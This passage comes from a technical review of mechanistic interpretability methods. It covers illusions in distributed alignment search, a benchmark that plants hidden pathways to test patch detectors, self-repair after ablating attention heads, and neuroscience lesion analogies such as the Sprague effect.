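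To find a real case, Makelov and colleagues returned to the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in layers 9 and 10 use this signal. The layer 8 MLP sits between them, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction inside that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it, then measured how much of the logit difference each patch removed. At 100%, the two names have equal logits, and above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit.

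| What they patched | In the MLP layer | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part in the null space | 0% | 13.9% |

(For the residual stream, "reads" refers to the three name movers alone, so other components can still respond to the last part.)

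Removing the null-space part leaves the residual stream direction with most of its effect, but the MLP direction loses most of its effect, even though its null-space part does nothing by itself. Patching the whole MLP layer makes the model slightly *better* at the task. The copying network shows the same pattern. An MLP layer can contain many disconnected directions because the null space of its output matrix covers at least 2,304 of the layer's 3,072 dimensions.

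Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in any MLP layer that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. The layer's activations will vary with the signal, and its output matrix can write in almost any direction, so DAS can combine the two into a single direction. When the researchers replaced the MLP weights with random numbers, they still found such a direction, and its effect was even stronger. Such a direction therefore need not reflect anything the layer has learned.

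They found the same pattern when they made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They also proved a close link between these patches and a popular method for editing facts in a model's weights. This link may explain why researchers had earlier been able to edit a fact in layers that did not seem to store it.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a team that includes the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that Makelov and colleagues discovered ordinary facts about how networks represent information. Inputs usually make activations vary in some directions that the next layer ignores, so a good DAS direction will often have a part in the null space.

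Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the null-space part is a bad test, because it would reject the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ in the copying network, which plainly carries the signal. They calculate that the remaining part, $(0,\ 0.4,\ 0.2)$, keeps only 20% of the effect, but they get this figure by leaving that part at its reduced length. Rescaled to length 1, it moves the output from 1 all the way to 5. They mention in a footnote that the code of Makelov and colleagues does rescale it, but wrongly say that this makes the problem worse.

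Their conclusion about the copying network still holds in another form, though. That network has a single output, so every direction that affects the output has the same connected part after rescaling. The deceptive direction therefore also passes the test. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP layer outputs 768 numbers.

Wu and colleagues make two further objections to the experiments. In the IOI task, patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Measuring an effect as a percentage of the logit difference can exaggerate small effects, since a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50%. But removing 46.7% of GPT-2's usual logit difference on this task cuts the odds from about 35 to 1 to about 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that three such components together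 would change the answer.

The objection to the factual experiments is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only produce that one answer. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms* (2026) gives another reason to test on new material. It found that in Pythia 1B, DAS failed to generalise to sentences unlike its training examples, while ordinary patching gave consistent results.

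The two teams agree about the data on the IOI task. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, intervening on the residual stream after layer 8 produced the predicted answer in 70% of cases, compared with 4% for the MLP layer. Neither team thinks GPT-2 keeps the information in the MLP direction. They disagree about whether that direction reveals a flaw in the method and how often it would mislead someone who used DAS carefully.

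Makelov and colleagues concede that their MLP result has another reading. The layer might contain two directions that both carry the signal but cancel each other, so that patching one of them alone breaks the balance. In the copying network, the two readings describe the same arithmetic. Patching from 5 into 1 changes the output by:

| Direction | Change in output |
|---|---|
| $(1,\ 1,\ 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | +4 |
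| $(1,\ -1,\ 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | −4 |
| $(0,\ 0,\ 1)$ | +4 |
| The whole hidden state | +4 |

Makelov and colleagues consider real cancellation unlikely, because it would have to occur in one MLP layer after another. The result with random weights seems to support them.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that this addition holds approximately in any network for small changes, so the effects of perpendicular parts add up to roughly the effect of the whole. A learned direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output the other way. They found that DAS directions often have this larger effect, and they attribute most of the excess to DAS's training, which rewards a larger effect without limit. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, a DAS direction just before the output changed the model's verdict on a movie review three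 times as much as swapping the entire input did. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of swapping the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned patch with a patch of the whole state at the same place. This comparison would have immediately revealed the problem with the MLP direction, which scored 46.7% against −8% for the whole state. By this standard, even the result for the residual stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues present as a success, is somewhat inflated, at 140.7% against 123.6%.

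### Planting hidden pathways

Nobody knows which patches in a real model succeed for the wrong reason, so nobody could score a method for detecting them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting hidden pathways themselves. They used GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject and choosing "he" or "she".

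Each planted unit reads a later layer's input $x$ along some direction $u$ and computes

$$a = \max(0,\ u \cdot x - b),$$

where $b$ is slightly above the largest value that $u \cdot x$ reaches on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of them, and the model's answers do not change. But an intervention may push $u \cdot x$ past the threshold. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time, in four versions:

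| Pathway | What it drives | What is abnormal when it fires |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | New units that write to the output | Units that should be silent are active |
| Hijack | One existing neuron | That neuron leaves its usual range |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons | Some of them leave their usual range |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each kept within its usual range | Only the combination |

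They then ran 1,405,500 interventions on the residual stream, across 928 configurations. These included ordinary patches of the whole state, mean-difference patches and several kinds of DAS, many of them stronger than usual. They labelled an intervention a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the predicted answer but the answer flipped back when they switched off the planted units.

An obvious way to detect such cases is to measure how far the patched state lies from the nearest natural one. Liu and Chen scored this detector by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the pronoun task, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46, and it never exceeded 0.62 on either task.

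A score below 0.5 means that the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small shift may be enough to activate a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the real mechanism often takes a larger one. Treating closeness as the warning sign would not help either, because the scores for both Pythia models were near chance on the verb task.

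Other measures at the site of the patch gave inconsistent scores. Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural states vary in each direction, scored from 0.28 to 0.82. Grant and colleagues' algorithm, which adds the unnatural part of a patched state to natural states and checks whether the output changes, scored from 0.23 to 0.87.

These results matter in practice because *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, already sorts patches in a similar way. It flags a patch as pernicious if the Mahalanobis distance and the effect are both large. Adding effect size is unlikely to fix the method, since every success in the benchmark had an effect large enough to produce the predicted answer.

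DAS often found the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task with one of the first three kinds of pathway present, 81 to 100% of its successful interventions got most of their margin from the planted units. On the verb task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Nothing in gradient descent steers DAS toward the model's own mechanism if a planted one is easier to use.

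They also tried restricted DAS, which cannot use the 32 directions in which natural states vary most or the direction DAS found in the unmodified model. If those directions contain all the real signal, restricted DAS should fail. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, with the first three kinds of pathway, it still succeeded on 12 to 26% of examples, and all of these successes relied mainly on the planted units.

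### Clamping the later neurons

Liu and Chen propose looking downstream instead. Their test reruns the patched network while holding each later MLP neuron within the range it shows on natural inputs that lead to the same answer. If $m$ is the margin by which the patched network favours its answer, and $m_{\text{clamped}}$ is the margin for that answer after clamping, the hidden-pathway contribution is

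$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max(0,\ m - m_{\text{clamped}})}{m_{\text{typical}}},$$

where $m_{\text{typical}}$ is the median margin on natural inputs. A score of 1 means that clamping removed as much support as the model usually has for an answer. Harmless null-space divergence never reaches the later neurons, so it scores zero.

For the silent, hijack and distributed pathways, this test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 in every model. These pathways are fairly easy targets, as Liu and Chen acknowledge. Clamping a planted unit whose natural range is zero is almost the same as switching it off, which is how they defined a wrong-mechanism success.

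In-range pathways are a fairer test, and on them the clamping score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Clamping could hardly score higher, because no single neuron leaves its range. Liu and Chen therefore tried moving each layer's activity towards similar natural activity before clamping, which can also correct abnormal combinations of neuron values. This raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on the verb task in Qwen2.5-7B. But on the pronoun task the score was 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.57 in GPT-2, so the method is not yet a reliable detector.

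Neuroscientists can record from downstream areas, as Otchy and colleagues did in HVC, but they cannot hold every downstream neuron within its usual range and repeat the same trial. Researchers can do this in an artificial network, which is an advantage of exact intervention. But clamping neurons this way is itself an intervention, and later components may compensate for it. The test also does not cover pathways that run through attention heads or other positions in the text.

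### Hidden pathways in unmodified models

The benchmark tests what happens if a hidden pathway exists. To find out how common such pathways are, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the same models without planted units, adding the IOI task for all but Pythia-1.4B. For whole-state patching, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes scored above 1 in any model and task, and none did in Qwen2.5-7B.

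Restricted DAS gave more varied results. In Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen excluded only the direction of greatest natural variation and the original DAS direction. Restricted DAS still succeeded on 24 to 33% of examples, depending on the task, but none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. The real signal probably extended beyond the excluded directions, which fits Wu and colleagues' view that such successes need not be illusions.

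In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of the 154 successes on the verb task (about 30%) scored above 1, as did 10 of 71 on the pronoun task. All of these came from patches at the last token of the sentence, which drove normally active neurons outside their usual range rather than activating silent ones. Liu and Chen call them only candidates, because without planted units there is no way to confirm that the mechanism was wrong.

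The figure of 0.8% is only partly reassuring. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the three easier kinds but at most 2.6% for the in-range kind. The check is therefore good evidence that ordinary patches rarely depend on neurons outside their usual range, at least on these tasks, but it provides almost no evidence about abnormal combinations. It also covers only the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had already advised researchers to patch because they expected fewer problems there. It is still unknown how often patches *inside* MLP layers give misleading results.

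### Keeping patched states natural

Another approach is to prevent the divergence. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that vary nearly independently. More of the possible combinations of their values then occur naturally, so a researcher can recombine them more freely without leaving the natural distribution.

Other researchers move activations along a curve through the natural states instead of along a straight line. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes one such method. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a curved path kept a model's predictions much closer to the intended distribution than a straight path, which pushed them far from it.

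Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS, which they call the counterfactual latent loss. Suppose a patch should give one variable the value $u$ and another the value $w$. They average natural activations that already have both values, call the result $h_{\text{CL}}$, and penalise the patched activation $\hat{h}$ for differing from it in position or direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h},\ h_{\text{CL}}).$$

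In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, a version of the penalty replaced the usual DAS objective. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. Directions trained this way also worked better on classes left out of training. Across 30 training runs, differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on left-out classes.

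The penalty does not distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues say that reducing total divergence cannot guarantee the absence of hidden pathways. Liu and Chen's results make this a serious limitation, because if interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism often produce states closer to natural ones than those that succeed through the right mechanism, pulling the patched state closer to natural states may not prevent the wrong-mechanism successes.

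Liu and Chen instead penalised unnatural activity in later layers, though they tried this only in GPT-2. On the pronoun task with the three easier kinds of pathway, the penalty cut the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on planted units from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate dropped only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty worked much less well for restricted DAS, which could not use the real mechanism. With the penalty, restricted DAS succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its successes still relied mainly on planted units.

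## Do other components make up for an ablated one?

Removing a component that the network uses may hardly change the output, because later components compensate for its absence. This effect, called self-repair, makes a small drop in performance hard to interpret, because either the component is unimportant or later components have made up for its loss.

In a transformer, researchers can at least measure how much compensation takes place. Every head adds its output to the residual stream, so they can calculate its direct effect, the amount that its own term adds to the logit of the right answer. They can then ablate the head, let the later layers run, and see how far the logit really falls. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two changes:

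$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit (its direct effect) and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Lesion studies have no equivalent of the direct effect, because nobody can calculate in advance how much a brain area contributes to a behaviour.

### Name movers and their backups

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking their IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Replacing one name mover's direct contribution had caused a large drop in the logit difference, but ablating all the name movers at once, while letting later heads' outputs change, lowered it by only 5%. They searched the ablated model again, found other heads now promoting the right name, and called the eight strongest backup name movers.

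In the intact model, four of these heads behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the last two mostly copy the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to the right name but lower its logit, so the team called them negative name movers. Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. If the name movers stop promoting a name, the negative heads may have less to suppress, which would also reduce the damage.

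On the prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29 and raised the direct contribution of the eight backups from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups' contribution grew as more name movers were removed. Holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model lowered the logit difference by another 0.57, about half of the 1.11 they had added. Other components presumably made up for some of the rest, so preventing some components from compensating may cause others to do so.

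### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had caused the compensation, since disabling random parts of a network during training encourages it to develop backup components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

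They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one layer at a time using activations from 15 other prompts. They expected each ablation to cause damage at least as large as the layer's direct effect, because later layers would also lose information they use. For most prompts and layers, the damage was smaller than the direct effect.

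The team found two causes. First, later attention layers can contribute more. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Second, late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the model's preferred token lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation. Almost all of the compensation there came from MLP layers lowering the logit less.

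It is not obvious why a model should be robust to damage that never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks components by accident, which would favor robustness, but they did not test this.

### Repair by rescaling

Both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary training text, then repeated the experiment in other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete. It also varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without a head that had been promoting the right token. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

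Part of it comes from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its size. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. The network then divides by a smaller number $S'$, which enlarges everything that remains:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

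Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution, without any other head or neuron compensating for the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They also ablated a head in the last layer, where only normalisation could compensate, and found that setting the head to zero could *raise* the logit of the token it had been promoting. Across models, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they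 treat this figure as only a rough indication. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalisation at its intact value.

They traced another part of self-repair to individual MLP neurons that normally counteract the ablated head. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 such neurons per layer, the most responsive neuron alone often made up for a tenth of one head's direct effect. But the most responsive neurons differed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

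### Was the opposition already there?

These neurons can make a network appear to repair itself when nothing has taken over the ablated component's work. Suppose head P adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron N responds to P's output by subtracting 0.7. Ablating P removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. By the definition above, the network has repaired 70% of the damage. But N has only stopped cancelling P's contribution, and the drop of 0.3 accurately measures P's net effect.

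Now suppose N contributes nothing while P is working and 0.7 when P is ablated. Ablating P again lowers the logit by 0.3, although P had been contributing the full 1. A researcher who took that drop as the measure of P's role in the intact network would badly underestimate it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is generally of the first kind. An ordinary ablation compares only two states of a component, so it cannot show whether later components respond in proportion to the change or switch on only when the change reaches a certain size. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the component's signal gradually.

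They use pairs of prompts with opposite right answers. Let $a$ be a component's activation on the current prompt and $a'$ its activation on the partner prompt. With the midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and the contrast $\Delta = a' - a$, replacing the activation with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the component's activation intact. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two prompts, so it no longer distinguishes them. A dose of −1 replaces it with the activation from the partner prompt, as ordinary patching does.

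Suppose the activation is 2 on the current prompt and 6 on its partner, so that $m = 4$ and $\Delta = 4$. On the partner prompt the two values swap, so $\Delta = -4$.

| Replacement value | Dose on the current prompt | Dose on the partner prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (current prompt's activation) | +1 | −1 |
| 4 (midpoint) | 0 | 0 |
| 6 (partner's activation) | −1 | +1 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | +2 | −2 |

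On the current prompt, zero ablation moves the activation further from its value on the partner prompt, which strengthens the signal the ablation was meant to remove. On the partner prompt, zero ablation more than reverses the signal.

Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the two answers are equally common, but the dose for individual pairs can be far from 0. If the average activation is 5 and a pair has activations of 3.5 and 4.5, the dose on the first prompt is 2 × (4 − 5)/1 = −2. The dose is larger when the contrast between the two prompts is smaller, and it reached an absolute value of 5.1 in the data of Ahmad and colleagues. With resampling from the same task, the dose depends on which donor prompt is randomly drawn. A donor with the same answer gives a dose near +1, which changes almost nothing, and a donor with the opposite answer gives a dose near −1.

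### Counterweights in four models

Ahmad and colleagues tested four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, on whether statements were true or false. The two statements in each pair differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53 to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. They set the core to a chosen dose and measured how much each later unit then contributed, by swapping in that unit's activation from the partner prompt. They propose that the contribution of a unit $r$ follows a straight line:

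$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes when the core is neutral, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how much its contribution changes with the core's signal. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, because it contributes more to the right answer as the core's signal weakens, and a unit with a positive slope is a relay.

For one neuron in layer 27 of the Qwen model, $\text{own}_r$ is about −1.79 and $\gamma_r$ about −1.16. The line gives a contribution of −2.95 in the intact model, close to the measured −2.86 for true statements and −2.88 for false ones. With a neutral core it gives −1.79. The neuron still pushes towards the wrong verdict, but by 1.16 logits less, so it seems to repair that much of the damage.

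The formula also shows that an ablation can affect two prompts unevenly. If the line held at such large doses, the zero ablation in the table would, for a counterweight with a slope of −1, lower the unit's contribution by 1 on the current prompt and raise it by 3 on the partner. A researcher who averaged over the pair would report a repair of 1, although neither prompt showed that change.

Ahmad and colleagues count 68 of the 81 later units in the test as following the law, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. A unit qualified if its slope differed reliably from zero, however poorly the line fitted, so the results at doses left out of the fitting are better evidence. They fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½, where the lines explained 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

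But these doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve should predict the responses fairly well. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments gave about a quarter of the straight-line fit's error, and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth. The responses therefore bend slightly, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge. They are still smooth enough that a sudden switch is unlikely for most of these units, at least for doses between −1 and +1, the range of natural activations. Below −1 the responses level off and the lines no longer fit.

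Ahmad and colleagues chose the units because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the ratio of counterweights to relays is weak evidence about the models as a whole. They also accept that their results don't rule out components that are silent in the intact model and switch on only after an ablation.

For a second task, they returned to IOI in GPT-2 small and varied the dose of name movers 9.6 and 9.9. This could affect ten heads in the last two layers. Seven, all counterweights, followed the law, and five of those were backup name movers. Negative name mover 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, −0.886, compared with −0.127 for the strongest backup. Two other backups had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. The tenth, negative head 11.10, followed a curve that became nearly straight when the team also controlled 10.7, which passes 11.10 much of the signal.

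### One explanation or several?

Ahmad and colleagues' account is closer than it first appears to that of Rushing and Nanda, who found self-repair too noisy for a single explanation. The neurons that Rushing and Nanda saw weaken after an ablation are counterweights, though they used a different name. They also found heads that weaken in proportion to how much of their own output a researcher adds to their input, which suggests a graded response. McGrath and colleagues likewise described their effects as approximately linear.

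Uncontrolled doses might also explain some of the noise. If resampling delivers a different dose each time, the apparent repair will vary even when every later component responds consistently. But this is untested on the ordinary text that Rushing and Nanda used, where tokens have no matched partners and the dose is undefined without further choices. I doubt it would explain all of the variation, because the responding neurons changed so much from prompt to prompt.

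Studies disagree about normalisation mostly because their methods differ. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that rescaling explains at most 4.5% of the response of three prominent counterweights. They shifted the core's activation towards the partner's value, which need not shrink the residual stream, and they say their calculation does not apply to deletion. *Conditional Co-Ablation* did delete heads, and the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance when normalisation was held fixed.

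Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divide the repair into separate amounts. They removed ten heads that copy names from GPT-2 XL. The rest of the model made up 0.97 logits of the lost contribution:

| Source of repair | Logits |
|---|---|
| Negative heads suppressing the right name less | 0.32 |
| Net change in all other heads and MLP layers | 0.51 |
| Normalisation (the remainder) | 0.14 |

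The first row clearly shows a release of existing opposition. The second is harder to classify because heads supply more of the answer and MLP neurons also oppose it less. One mechanism could explain both rows if all these components respond gradually to the missing signal, but the third row needs a separate explanation.

It is hard to say whether the backup heads are "released" or "recruited". They already contributed 0.57 logits before any ablation, and they contributed steadily more as the name movers' signal weakened, so they were hardly dormant. Yet they contribute more toward the right name after the ablation, as most people would expect of a backup. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it also signals that the job is done. On this view, ablating a name mover removes the signal that was suppressing the later heads. They call the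 idea speculative, and note that other components do not seem to make up for the loss of some other kinds of head at all.

The drop after an ablation measures how much difference a head makes once other components have responded to its removal, while the direct effect measures how much the head itself contributes. Self-repair leads to wrong inferences mainly when researchers use one as a measure of the other.

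### Less repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues also compared six Pythia models on IOI, at points where the removed heads had been supplying 0.5 logits in each model. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network more than made up for the loss, and the logit difference rose slightly. In the largest, with 12 billion, it fell by 0.38 logits. One reason is that the negative heads had been subtracting less from the logit difference in the largest model, about 0.2 logits compared with 1.1 in the smallest, so less could be restored when they weakened.

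The largest model still had protective responses. In another test, removing heads that had supplied 0.85 logits lowered the output by 0.58. Holding the responding backup heads at their intact outputs increased the drop to 0.88. Freezing later heads in this way is probably the most direct check for compensation.

A small drop after an ablation is therefore weaker evidence that a component is unimportant in the small Pythia models than in the large ones. Size is probably not the only factor, since the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied restored about 70% of the loss, though they used a different task and removed whole layers.

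### Retraining after the damage

The weights are frozen, so all of this repair is comparable only to the fastest recovery after acute inactivation. Counterweights, for instance, resemble a brain area that becomes more active when it loses the input that restrained it. Removing a part and then retraining the network is a closer match to a chronic lesion.

*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) removed neurons from a model that identifies names of people, places and other entities in text, then retrained it. Removing randomly chosen neurons lowered the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.443 to 0.219. Two passes through the training data raised it to 0.330, and further training brought it slightly above its original value. Removing neurons associated with a particular concept did less damage, and the model recovered faster. As after a brain lesion, recovery does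 not show that the original model made no use of the removed neurons.

Researchers can also choose which part of a network relearns after damage, which they cannot do in animal experiments. *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026) disabled a pathway modelled on the cerebellum in a small recurrent network, then retrained only the final step, which converts the network's internal state into an answer. If the damage had only left that step poorly matched to its input, retraining it should have restored performance. Performance recovered partially on a matching task and very little on a task about odd and even counts, where accuracy stayed near chance at most levels of difficulty. The pathway evidently did more than keep the internal state in the form that the final step was originally trained on.

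Recovery can also mean that the old mechanism returns. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes a model damaged by training on corrupted data. After three passes of training on clean data, the model had re-formed its original mechanism for comparing numbers, including an attention head that had dropped out of the circuit. A network can recover this way only if the damaged part is still there to be retrained, and a true lesion removes it.

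The timing of the removal also matters. *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition* (2026) removed one class of units from a simulated network at different stages of training. None of 13 networks failed when trained without these units from the start. One of them reached 99.5% accuracy this way, but only 53% when it lost the units after five rounds of training, and at least 89% when it lost them after ten rounds or more. According to the paper, the other units had begun to adapt to signals from the removed ones, and the early removal disrupted what they had learned.

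## What is missed when parts are removed one at a time?

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only because they ablated several name movers together. Neuroscientists who combined lesions have seen a second lesion restore a function that the first one abolished.

### The Sprague effect

James Sprague described the classic case in *Interaction of cortex and superior colliculus in mediation of visually guided behavior* (1966). Removing all the cortex at the back and side of one hemisphere blinded a cat to the opposite half of its visual field. Most people considered this blindness permanent because the visual cortex was gone. Sprague then removed the superior colliculus, a visual structure in the midbrain, on the other side of the brain, and vision returned to the blind half. Cutting the fibres that join the two colliculi had the same effect.

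The cats could evidently see without the missing cortex. The colliculus on the damaged side could still guide behaviour, but after the first lesion something was suppressing it, which Sprague thought was inhibition from the opposite colliculus. If so, the blindness was largely a remote effect of the cortical lesion, like the finches' babbling when muscimol in Nif disabled HVC.

*Seeing without a Scene* gives a different source for the inhibition. When experimenters injected the opposite colliculus with ibotenic acid, which kills cells but spares fibres passing through, the animals did not recover. The fibres that matter seem to start in the substantia nigra, a deeper structure, and run through one colliculus to inhibit the other. Sprague's surgery would have cut these fibres too, so it was probably a mistake to infer from the recovery he saw that the inhibition came from the colliculus itself.

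The effect has also been reported in humans and rodents. *Unilateral spatial neglect recovery after sequential strokes* (Vuilleumier and colleagues, 1996) describes a patient who had severe neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space, after a stroke in the right parietal cortex. The neglect abruptly disappeared after a second stroke, in the left frontal lobe. This is a single patient, but gradual recovery would not explain such a sudden improvement. In rodents, *A frontal transcallosal inhibition loop mediates interhemispheric balance in visuospatial processing* reports that silencing a frontal area on both sides cancelled the bias caused by silencing or damaging one side. *Perturbation-driven paradoxical facilitation of visuospatial function* reviews attempts to treat neglect on the same principle, using magnetic or electrical brain stimulation.

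In *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input*, Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2026) found no such rescue in monkeys. They silenced the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eye to visual cortex, and visual responses in the colliculus on the same side fell by 98%, from 43.3 to 0.8 spikes per second. When they also silenced the opposite colliculus, the responses of the 31 neurons they were recording did not come back. They concluded that inhibition from the other side had not caused the loss. But their result may not contradict Sprague's. Only 5 to 10% of the fibres leaving a monkey's retina go straight to the colliculus, so there may have been little visual input for the second inactivation to release from inhibition. And if the important inhibition comes from passing fibres, a drug such as muscimol would not remove it, because it leaves those fibres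 working.

Monkeys do show the opposite kind of interaction between the same two structures. *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* describes experiments in which monkeys could still detect spots of light after only the colliculus was destroyed. Removing only the primary visual cortex made them miss spots in part of the visual field, but they recovered over a month or two. Monkeys with both lesions were completely blind wherever the affected parts of the field overlapped. Destroying only the colliculus would have suggested that it plays no part in detecting spots.

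### Nineteen neurons and a self-connection

No experimenter can lesion every part of a brain in every combination. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Kayson Fakhar and Claus Hilgetag came fairly close with a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm designed the network by adding and removing neurons and connections. Its inputs are 12 numbers that summarise two frames of the game, and each of its six output neurons stands for an action. It scored 337 on average, far below the human score of 1,652 but well above the 148 scored by choosing actions at random.

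They first removed one neuron at a time. Most removals made little difference, and only two, both of input neurons, did serious damage. Removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections had almost no effect. They then cut one connection at a time. Cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut, and far more than removing the whole neuron.

Neuron 0 stands for the action "do nothing". Input neuron −4 excites it, and neuron 0 also inhibits itself, which limits its activity.

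- If only the self-connection is missing, neuron 0 becomes overactive and wins the competition with the other outputs, so the player freezes.
- If only the input from −4 is missing, nothing happens, because neuron 0 was already quiet.
- If both are missing, neuron 0 stays quiet and the score recovers.

Removing neuron 0 cuts both connections. This is a small-scale version of the Sprague effect, and the network could not have reorganised because its weights were fixed throughout. Fakhar and Hilgetag remark that the arrangement is clumsy, since evolution could have deleted the troublesome input instead of adding a brake.

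### The Shapley value

Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value from game theory to account for all such combinations. It divides a team's winnings among its members when some are useful only together and others can stand in for each other.

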